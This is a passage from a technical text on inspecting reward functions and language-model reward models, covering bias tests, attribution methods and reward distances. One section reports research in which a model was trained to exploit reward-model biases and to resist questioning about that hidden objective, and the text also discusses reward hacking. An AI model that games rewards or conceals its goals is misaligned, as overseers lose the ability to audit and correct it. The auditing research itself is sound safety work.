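Someone has to decide whether a reward depends on the right features. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, turn this decision into a test that also improves the reward. In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for people crossing the road with dogs. The recordings fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians whatever their dogs do, only for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. If the car learns to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it may not stop for a dog on its own.

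The procedure is as follows:

1. Learn the most probable reward function from ranked recordings.
2. Choose a recorded state and show a person, the tester, the reward for that state and how much each feature contributes to it.
3. If the tester rejects the explanation, show them the explanation from another reward function that fits the recordings, and ask which is closer to the right reasoning. A tester who knows the correct contributions can supply them instead.
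4. Learn the reward again from both the recordings and the feedback, and repeat until the tester approves every explanation.

In an earlier version, *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (2023), the tester is the person who gave the demonstrations.

The explanation for an ordinary scene with both a dog and its owner would show a low weight for dogs, which is enough to reveal the problem, so the tester doesn't have to imagine a dog without an owner. This works best if the reward is a weighted sum of features, because its gradient is then the list of weights and is the same in every state. In that case, one correct explanation from the tester determines the whole reward. If the tester only ranks pairs of explanations, each answer rules out half of the remaining reward functions on average, so about 7 answers rule out 99% of them. This calculation assumes that the explanations are random,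 which Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. Their experiments used 64 rankings for weighted-sum rewards.

Many saliency maps show only the absolute value of the gradient. A tester then can't tell whether the car gets a reward or a penalty for stopping for dogs. With d features, up to 2^d combinations of signs remain possible. The next table shows how much this affects average true returns with ranked explanations, in test environments that differ from the training ones.

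| Task | No explanations | Gradients with signs | Absolute values only | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for pedestrians and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Plan a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins, avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

In the task with dogs, absolute values led to a worse result than no explanations, because they indicated that dogs were important but not whether to stop for them. In the water task, the recordings didn't show whether the penalty came from the water or from its location. The learner only needed to identify which feature mattered, so the signs made no difference. Adding more recordings didn't solve the problem, because accuracy stopped improving after 128 recordings for the weighted sums and 1,024 for the neural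 networks.

These results assume that the tester always gives accurate feedback. Giving exact contributions is especially hard because the tester must specify the weights, which Abbeel and Ng could not confidently do for their own driving. Ranking explanations is easier, but a tester who compares them with the intended weights may reject a reward that differs only by harmless shaping.

The last two tasks in the table use neural networks, whose gradients can change from state to state, so an explanation that looks right for a recorded scene guarantees nothing about a new one. An explanation can also look wrong when the model is right, as in the corridor model whose gradient almost vanished in cell 5. Mahmud and colleagues have the tester choose the scenes or sample them at random, and leave selecting critical states automatically to future work.

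## Inspecting the reward models used to train language models

A reward model for a language model takes a prompt and a complete answer and outputs a single score. Its developer usually starts from a trained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's last internal values. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after one step.

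The training data are comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. If x is the prompt and r the score, training minimises the average of

log[1 + exp(r(x, rejected answer) − r(x, chosen answer))],

which is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the person's choice.

The developer then trains a language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If this training reaches its optimum, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

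(original probability of y) × exp(r(x, y) / λ),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The trained model therefore depends on both the scores and the language model that the developer started with, so a fault in the scores may or may not show up in what the language model writes.

### Scores for different prompts

The table shows invented scores from two reward models. The second adds 5 to every answer to the second prompt.

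| Prompt | Answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | Canberra | 2 | 2 |
| Name the capital of Australia | Sydney | −1 | −1 |
| Write a line about rain | The better line | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Write a line about rain | The weaker line | 0 | 5 |

Both models predict that people prefer Canberra to Sydney 95% of the time and the better line to the weaker one 62% of the time. Training never compares Canberra with a line about rain, so it can't distinguish between the two models. It also can't distinguish between models that differ only by a constant c(x) added to the scores of all answers to a prompt x. The comparisons provide no evidence that the second model values a weak line of poetry above a correct fact, although an inspector who saw only its scores might conclude that it does.

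Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x is a case of potential shaping. The episode ends after the answer, so the final state has a potential of 0, and giving the prompt a potential of −c(x) adds c(x) to each reward. The constant also cancels out of the formula for the trained language model, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor.

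They do matter when someone pools answers to different prompts, for example to select training data. If we keep the two highest-scoring answers in the table, we keep Canberra and the better line using the first model's scores, but both lines using the second's.

In practice, the constants can still carry useful information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. For each reward model, they selected the 30% of all the answers that scored highest, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 for all six of the main reward models. The original selections had averaged 3.20 to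 3.33, and a random selection would average 2.83.

The two largest losses were for models trained on pairwise preferences, whose training objective doesn't determine the constants. One likely reason is that a network can't set a separate constant for each prompt. It has to compute all its scores from shared features, so a feature that marks good answers to one prompt may also raise the scores of good answers to another. But the training objective doesn't guarantee this for any particular pair of prompts.

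A reward model's accuracy in ranking answers to the same prompt is a poor guide to how well its scores compare answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some small reward models to match the average rating of each prompt's answers, and others without this target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the target ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, with an accuracy of 76.1% compared with 75.3%. But when the models selected answers from the whole pool, across prompts, the answers chosen by the models without the target had an average rating 0.118 lower. These ratings measure the selected answers, not the performance of a language model trained on them.

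### Swapping the two answers

Some reward models read both answers together and output a verdict on which is better. Let d(A, B) be positive if the model prefers the answer shown first. Since the order of presentation has nothing to do with quality, swapping the answers should reverse the verdict, so that d(B, A) = −d(A, B). We can split any verdict into two parts:

d(A, B) = [d(A, B) − d(B, A)] / 2 + [d(A, B) + d(B, A)] / 2.

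The first part is the preference between the answers, and the second is the bias toward the first position. For example, if d(A, B) = 1.5 and d(B, A) = 0.5, the model favours whichever answer comes first, with a preference for A of 0.5 and a position bias of 1. Running the model in both orders and keeping only the preference removes the bias. Averaging over the corridor's mirror symmetry required an assumption about what the demonstrator wanted, but here the symmetry comes from the task itself.

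*FormalRewardBench* (2026) applied the swap test to models choosing which of two mathematical proofs was correct. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist theorem prover, chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 85.0% and 69.7%. A model can pass the test and still be inaccurate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave consistent verdicts for 98.4% of the pairs, but its accuracy was 0%.

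Testing a model with the answers in only one order can therefore make it look much better or worse than it is. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the model RRM-7B scored 75.8 on one benchmark with one order and 29.6 with another. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a judgement as correct only if the model picks the better answer in both orders. Under this measure, a model that guesses at random scores 25% instead of 50%, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%.

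The rate of reversals also depends on the test pairs. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, reports that swapping the order of the videos changed one model's preference for 29.9% of pairs in one test set and 10.4% in another. We would expect a difference even if the bias were constant. A position bias of 1 changes the outcome only when the model's preference between the two videos is weaker than 1, so a test set with many close pairs produces more reversals.

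A model that picks the first answer half the time can still have position bias. For example, a model that always picked the first of two poems and the second of two essays could average 50%. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a model that initially favoured the second answer. During reinforcement learning, its rate of choosing the first answer moved toward 50%, but kept varying between batches until the researchers added a correction for position bias.

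The swap changes only the order of the answers, so if the verdict changes, the order caused the change. The effect on a language model depends on how training presents the answers. If the language model's new answer always came first, a judge strongly biased towards the first answer would approve of almost anything the model wrote. The paper on rubric-based rewards randomises the order when it collects rewards for training, which turns a consistent advantage into noise. Its swap results measure the judges' bias, but don't show how much the trained language model would have changed.

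### Colouring the words of an answer

A token is a word or part of a word, and a token-level score map colours each token by its contribution to the score. One way to measure the contribution is to remove the token and see how much the score falls. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) does this by replacing the token's internal representation with that of a padding token, the filler used to make texts equal in length. Another way is to compute the token's Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding the token to different subsets of the other tokens. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a score of 2.1 for "I like apples" among the three words.

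The two methods can even disagree about the sign. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to the answer "not bad", −2 to "bad", and 0 to both "not" and an empty answer.

| Word | Fall in score when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1 − (−2) = 3 | (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5 |
| bad | 1 − 0 = 1 | (−2 + 1) / 2 = −0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 1 |

The removal map colours "bad" as raising the score, because "not bad" scores higher than "not". But the Shapley map colours "bad" as lowering the score, because the Shapley calculation also includes the effect of adding "bad" to an empty answer. Both calculations are correct, so a reader needs to know which one produced the colours.

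An answer's Shapley values add up to its score minus the score of an empty answer. The subtraction cancels the per-prompt constant, so the totals still rank the answers to each prompt correctly. Removal effects needn't add up to anything meaningful, so the method that uses padding tokens normalises these effects and uses them as weights to divide up the original reward.

Both papers turn token scores into more detailed rewards for training. If these rewards improved training, that would show they are a useful signal, but not that someone reading a map of the scores would understand what the reward model responds to. Removing a token and measuring the result is a causal test in a narrow sense, but the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data. Blurring parts of an image has the same weakness. When the map highlights a word, that is a reason to try a natural rewording.

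### Scoring every one-word answer

If answers are short enough, an inspector can score every possible one instead of choosing which to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten openly available reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the results. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 language models and 256,000 for those built on Gemma language models.

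Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while the Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one gave them mainly to fragments of computer code. Both models also ranked words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers of the training data, but the search can't test this explanation.

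They compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million pairwise choices between things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the users was only 0.29. Out of more than 7,000 entries, the users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users aren't a representative sample, and they saw images that the reward models didn't, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

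The researchers also ran the search with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest". The ranking for "worst" wasn't simply the reverse of the ranking for "best". Some tokens scored well for both prompts, including "depends" and the rare word "sonder", which means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. So an inspector who finds what a model rewards for one prompt can't assume that it penalises the same things for the opposite prompt.

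Longer answers can't be searched exhaustively, so the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the original prompt, it found that putting asterisks around "LOVE", as if to make it bold, raised the Gemma-based model's score from 4.56 to 9.05. The two scores are comparable because they belong to the same prompt, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference predicts that people would prefer the version with asterisks 99% of the time.

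The search gives the exact score of every token but doesn't explain the scores. A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested one explanation experimentally. It first extended the search to 54 prompts and used established lists of words related to "agency", such as "success" and "skills", and "communion", such as "love" and "friends". For positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher.

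They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons. Since only the starting model varied, this is good evidence that the starting model causes part of the difference in scores. This also fits the earlier point about identifiability, because when the comparisons don't fully determine the reward, something else has to determine the rest.

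The 2025 paper leaves open how these scores affect a trained language model. The follow-up argues that they would affect it, because training favours the highest-scoring answers. But the original Llama and Gemma models already have the same leanings as the reward models built on them. If a Gemma model trained against a Gemma-based reward model talks about love, that could come from the original model or from the reward model. One could test this directly by training two copies of one language model, each against a different one of the two reward models, and comparing what they write.

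### Rewriting one attribute

Longer answers require different methods, because an inspector usually wants to know about attributes such as length, tone or confidence. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers isn't a reliable way to measure the effect of length, since the long ones may also be more accurate or better formatted. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead have a language model rewrite each answer to change one attribute and leave everything else the same. But the rewriter also makes other changes, such as correcting typos.

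Their solution is to rewrite twice and compare only rewritten answers with each other. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel. One such review went through these steps:

1. The original starts with a vowel and contains typos. Its score is −7.6.
2. The first rewrite starts with a consonant, and the rewriter has corrected the typos. The score is −5.6.
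3. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again and has no typos. The score is still −5.6.

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0. Across the whole data set, the estimates from raw averages and single rewrites got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

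The proof that this works assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the attribute. The first assumption holds for typos if the rewriter always corrects them. It may fail when the attribute is length, because a rewriter tends to add examples when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The effect of length estimated from the double rewrite would then include the effect of the examples.

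Reber and colleagues found much larger effects of length with raw averages than with double rewrites, across several reward models. Some of what looks like a preference for long answers may therefore come from the data used to measure it. One model was designed to have less length bias than another, but the double rewrites showed a smaller improvement than the raw averages did. The double-rewrite method measures a causal effect on the reward model if its assumptions hold, but Reber and colleagues say it's unclear how this effect translates into the behaviour of a language model trained on the reward.

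Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used mathematics questions for a similar test, which let them lengthen an answer and still check that it was correct. For each question they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, and then with a wordier version of the correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477. An older reward model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one far more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

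They also found that adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for sounding certain, but the result concerns only how the reward models rank answers.

### Explaining one verdict

Attribute rewriting estimates an average effect, whereas a contrastive explanation concerns one comparison. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explained why a language model predicted one word instead of a named alternative. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies the idea to a reward model's preference between two answers. It changes an answer along named attributes and checks whether the preference changes. A new answer that reverses the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that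 doesn't is called a semifactual.

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.2. If a politer version of B scores 2.3, the added politeness was enough to reverse the ranking. If a more detailed version of B scores 1.9, the added detail raised the score but didn't reverse the ranking. The explanation needs both kinds of result, since the second, called a semifactual, shows a change that was not enough.

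Whether a change reverses the verdict depends on how close the two answers' scores were to begin with. Politeness added 1.1 to B's score, which would not have changed the verdict if A had scored 3. A count of reversals across many pairs therefore reflects both the attribute's effect and how close the scores were, so reports should include the changes in score along with the counts. The rewriter's side effects are also a problem here, because a more polite answer may be longer. The 2024 paper adds that there is no guarantee of finding a counterfactual for every comparison.

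After filtering its explanations with counterfactual tests and grouping the rest, *RewardExplainer* had six candidate faults that a language model might exploit. To correct them, it took pairs of answers and inserted one of the faults into the rejected answer while trying to preserve its meaning and quality. Fine-tuning three reward models on these pairs improved their results on two benchmarks for such faults and largely preserved their general accuracy. The improvement is evidence that the explanations describe the reward models accurately, but it doesn't show how a language model trained on an improved reward model would change.

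### Features inside the reward model

The internal values of a network are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express these values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A person or another model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it.

Reward models suit this method because the score is a weighted sum of the last internal values. As Nadaf notes, if feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and w contains the weights of the final sum, the score is approximately

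Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + a constant.

For example, a feature for hedging with an activation of 3 and a product w · dᵢ of −0.4 would contribute −1.2 to the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so that researchers can trace each score to a small number of features.

The sum shows which features go into a score, but not whether their labels are right or what would happen if the features changed. The equation also applies less directly to earlier layers, because later layers still process their features. Nadaf applied the final weights to every layer of two reward models and looked for the point where the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer reached half its final size. For helpfulness, this happened on average 90% of the way through one model and 73% through the other. An autoencoder on a middle layer may therefore find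 features that represent an answer but don't yet show how the model will score it.

Researchers have also intervened on the data or the features. *SAFER* (2025) identifies features related to safety and uses them to choose which comparisons in the training data to corrupt or clean up. If the features track safety, corrupting a few of these comparisons should make the retrained reward model less safe. This experiment tests whether the features help find influential data, which is slightly different from testing whether the model uses them to compute its score.

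Fein and colleagues intervene more directly and don't need an autoencoder. They average the last internal values for hedged answers and for direct ones, and take the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove this direction from the values h of each new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

Removing a direction p from h subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from the score, because the score is a weighted sum of h. If two answers have the same value of p · h, the gap between their scores doesn't change. Removing the hedging direction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models tested. Afterwards, each model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where it had ranked the plain answers wrongly. The method also reduced length bias, but it was much less effective against sycophancy (the tendency to reward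 agreement with the user), which is evidently too complex for a single direction to capture.

The clearest evidence of an effect on a language model comes from *BiasReducer* (2026). It learns a set of corrections for particular attributes and selects which ones to apply to a new data set, without retraining the reward model. Across five reward models, one version raised the average results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The edited rewards also reduced unnecessary length and sycophancy in two further tests. The first used them to choose the highest-scoring of several generated answers without changing the language model, and the second used them to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

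This connects a change inside the reward model to a change in what the trained language model writes. But the result supports the corrections only as a group. Confirming the label on any one correction would require applying it alone, training a language model on the edited reward, and checking that the named behaviour changes while others don't.

### Planting a bias to test the auditors

It's hard to evaluate an inspection method when nobody knows what there is to find, so researchers can plant a fault deliberately. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a language model that exploits invented faults of reward models and hides this. They based it on earlier work in which four teams investigated a similar model.

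They trained the model in three stages:

1. It learned from synthetic documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and chocolate in recipes.
2. It learned from pairs of its own answers to prefer those that exploited more of these biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage.
3. It learned to resist questions designed to make it reveal its objective.

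The second stage made the model exploit the described biases more often, including five it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Someone who inspected only that stage's rewards would not have predicted those five. The model had learned about them from the documents, so its behaviour depended on what it had read about reward models as well as on the rewards. The reward was a classifier's count of how many of the biases each answer exploited, rather than the output of a reward model that had these biases.

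Before the third stage, automated questioning often led the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, it almost never did, even when the questioner knew what the objective was. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also failed, as did having it complete a third-person description of the assistant. In the earlier work, these two techniques had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

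Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the language model with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama model. Among the 20 most active features at a particular point in the conversation, they found one that fires when the model exploits a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding decimal places. It also fires on the synthetic documents about biases. But in the original model it fires mainly on technical and scientific text, so an auditor who didn't know about the planted objective might have dismissed it. The firing pattern is a correlation, and suppressing the feature to see whether the exploitation stops would be a stronger test. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new audit with human teams, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped auditors.

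## What a plausible picture leaves unproved, and the tests that go further

Unless a fault was planted, an auditor doesn't know whether there is one to find. Most inspections end when the heatmap is bright at the goal, the saliency map highlights the right objects and nothing looks odd. These results don't prove that the model has learned the intended reward. A normal-looking picture can contain a single disastrous value, the fault may lie in inputs that nobody plotted, or the method or its reader may be mistaken. An odd picture can also come from a harmless reward function. Researchers have developed tests for each of these problems, though none is conclusive.

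### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

Potential shaping changed the map of the goal reward from (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) to (4, −5, 0, 0, 1) without changing the optimal policy. Comparing two reward functions number by number would therefore exaggerate the difference between them. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is 0 for any two reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling. It first replaces the reward of each step with

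R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. This removes the shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

In the shaped corridor, the step from cell 2 to cell 1 earns 9. A jump from cell 1 to a random cell earns −8 on average, a jump from cell 2 earns 2, and a jump from a random cell earns 0. The standardised reward for the step is therefore 9 + 0.9 × (−8) − 2 − 0 = −0.2. Under the unshaped goal reward, the step earns 0 and all three averages are 0.2, so its standardised reward is 0 + 0.18 − 0.2 − 0.18 = −0.2. The standardised rewards also match on every other step, so the distance between the two reward functions is 0.

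Most of these random jumps can't happen in the corridor, so EPIC is sensitive to outputs that have no effect on behaviour there. For example, the earlier model that outputs 3 on impossible steps into cell 3 matches the goal reward everywhere else, yet its EPIC distance from the goal reward is 0.24.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that take the transition probabilities into account. One version works as follows:

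1. Choose any fixed policy. Replace the reward of each step with the expected advantage of its action, meaning how much better it is to take this action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. This removes both shaping and successor redistribution.
2. Divide each reward function by its overall size, which removes scale.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the results, which ranges from 0 to 2.

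If the fixed policy always goes right, going left from cell 4 has an advantage of 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 under the goal reward. The table compares several reward functions with the goal reward. For EPIC, the ten possible steps have equal weight.

| Learned reward | EPIC distance | STARC distance | True return lost by an optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for cell 1 by mistake | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
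| Both ends | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0 to 9, depending on how it breaks the tie |
| Left penalty | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Mirror image | 0.79 | 1.73 | 9 |

EPIC puts the left penalty farther from the goal reward than the both-ends reward is, even though an agent that optimizes the left penalty loses none of the goal reward. STARC puts the left penalty closer, but still not at distance 0, because the left penalty ranks some imperfect policies differently from the goal reward.

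Both distances come with a guarantee about regret, the true return that an agent loses by following the wrong policy. For EPIC, the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16K × (size of the true reward function) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where K measures how far the coverage distribution underweights the steps that the optimal policies take. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the coverage includes those steps. It is also very loose. In the corridor K is 10, and the distance has to be about 0.01 or less before the bound rules out a loss of 9, the largest possible.

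Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that the bound depends on the size of the reward function when it should depend on the range of returns. Shaping the goal reward with a potential of 1,000 in cell 1 would make the reward function enormous and the bound useless, although the returns of the best and worst policies would still differ by 9. They prove that worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range of returns, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and the distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. However, the guarantee applies to only one environment, so an inspector has to recalculate the distance if someone puts up a barrier.

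The experimental evidence somewhat favours STARC. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. EPIC can still be useful in practice. In a maze with a wall between the agent and the goal, Gleave and colleagues found that two learned rewards at EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward trained agents nearly as well as the true reward did. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, trained agents that did far worse. The same pattern held after the researchers moved the wall.

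According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), computing EPIC exactly requires the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Larger environments require sampling, which can introduce large errors. When Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm, two reward functions that differed only by shaping came out about 0.9 apart instead of 0. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, but an inspector could have learned very little from a single estimate of 0.9.

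An even bigger limitation is that measuring a distance requires a second reward function. Researchers can use the true reward on a benchmark, but people usually learn a reward because nobody could write it down. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, since a large group of similar models is more likely to be correct. This helps with errors peculiar to one method, but models trained on the same demonstrations may share a mistake, for example if no demonstrator went near cell 1.

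### A stray cell worth the detour

Two heatmaps can also look almost identical but lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the environment is a 100 × 100 grid with a discount factor of 0.999. The intended reward is 1 for each step the agent spends in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward is the same, except that it gives 1.1 for each step in one other cell.

Once the agent arrives, staying in the goal forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000, and staying in the stray cell is worth 1,100. If the stray cell takes k more steps to reach than the goal, it is the better choice as long as

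1.1 × 0.999^k > 1,

which holds for k up to 95. An optimal agent would therefore walk up to 95 extra steps to the stray cell and stay there, for a true return of 0. On a printed map 10 centimetres wide, the cause would be a square one millimetre across.

The length of detour the agent would accept depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.99 it would accept a detour of only 9 steps, and at the corridor's 0.9 it wouldn't accept any. A patient agent has more time to profit from a slightly higher reward, so small errors far from the goal matter more. To judge the danger, an inspector therefore needs the discount factor and the distances as well as the colour of the stray cell.

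The average error across the map is only 0.00011 per cell. To see how small it would have to be to guarantee good behaviour, let ε be the average absolute error on the training data and p the share of the data that comes from the rarest cell. The error in any cell is then at most ε/p, so an optimal agent for the learned reward loses at most

2ε / [p(1 − γ)].

If the data cover all 10,000 cells equally, this is 20 million times ε. Guaranteeing a loss below 10, or 1% of the goal's value, would require an average error below 0.0000005. If the data never include some cell, then p is 0 and no average error is low enough. (This bound is elementary and deliberately pessimistic, since it allows all the error to be in one place.)

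EPIC can detect the stray cell only if the coverage includes it. The distance between the two rewards is about 0.40 when all cells are weighted equally and 0 when the stray cell is left out. Gleave and colleagues found the same with Mirage, a maze reward they built with a false peak to defeat such methods. On steps from random exploration, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than half that of the best learned reward. On a mixture of random and expert steps, it was 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward.

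On a map this small, it is easier to compute the optimal policy for the learned reward and see where it leads. This accounts for distances and discounting automatically. But the result holds only for the map and starting cell the inspector tried, and in larger environments nobody can compute the optimal policy exactly.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

Developers of reward models for language models face the same gap between average error and behaviour. They usually test a reward model on a benchmark, which measures how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. Suppose four answers to a prompt have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. One reward model swaps the two worst answers and another swaps the two best. Both rank five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. A language model trained to write the highest-scoring answer would write the best answer under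 the first reward model but the second-best under the other.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes this objection to ranking accuracy and proposes versions that weight each error by how much harm it does in training. Across three families of language models, these versions usually correlated better with training results than ranking accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the language model tends to write. For example, suppose a language model writes answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. Training raises the log-odds of A at a rate proportional to

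p(1 − p) × (score of A − score of B).

If p is 0.5, scores of 1 and 0 give a rate of 0.25, while scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give 0.0025, although both reward models rank the answers correctly. A less accurate reward model can therefore train a language model better if it puts more distance between the scores of the answers that matter. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would help in this example, but not if the same reward model already gives widely spread scores to answers to other prompts. The best reward model also depends on the language model, because different language models write different answers.

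In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Scores correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning, the scores helped but were not enough to choose a reward model. The top-scoring reward model could be a bad choice, because results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages.

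One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged, so the answers stay similar to those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning changes the model, which may then produce answers that no benchmark contains.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a clear case in which benchmark scores failed to predict how well reward models would work in training. Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same language model with the same settings. The quality of the answers kept improving in one run and collapsed in the other, but the reward rose steadily in both, so the reward curves alone would not have revealed the collapse.

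*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that scores on the original RewardBench tracked the overall quality of reward models, but a higher score didn't always lead to better results after training. Language models trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning results than those of other benchmarks. Benchmarks may therefore predict training results well when they closely match the intended use, although this evidence comes from the benchmark's own developers.

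### Training a new agent on the finished reward

An agent that trains alongside a reward model can behave well even if the finished reward model is faulty. The agent learned from a series of changing reward models and may never have encountered the faults of the last one.

Suppose the final reward model for the corridor gives 1 for cell 5 and 1.5 for cell 1. The agent settled on going right early in training and no longer visits cell 1. A new agent that explores both ends will find that going left returns 13.5 and going right only 9, so it will go left. A heatmap of all five cells would show the higher reward at cell 1, but a heatmap can't show every state in an environment with infinitely many.

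Relearning can reveal such faults. The inspector freezes the reward model, trains a new agent on it from scratch and measures the new agent's true return. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They generated 2,000 comparisons per run from the true reward and varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each model.

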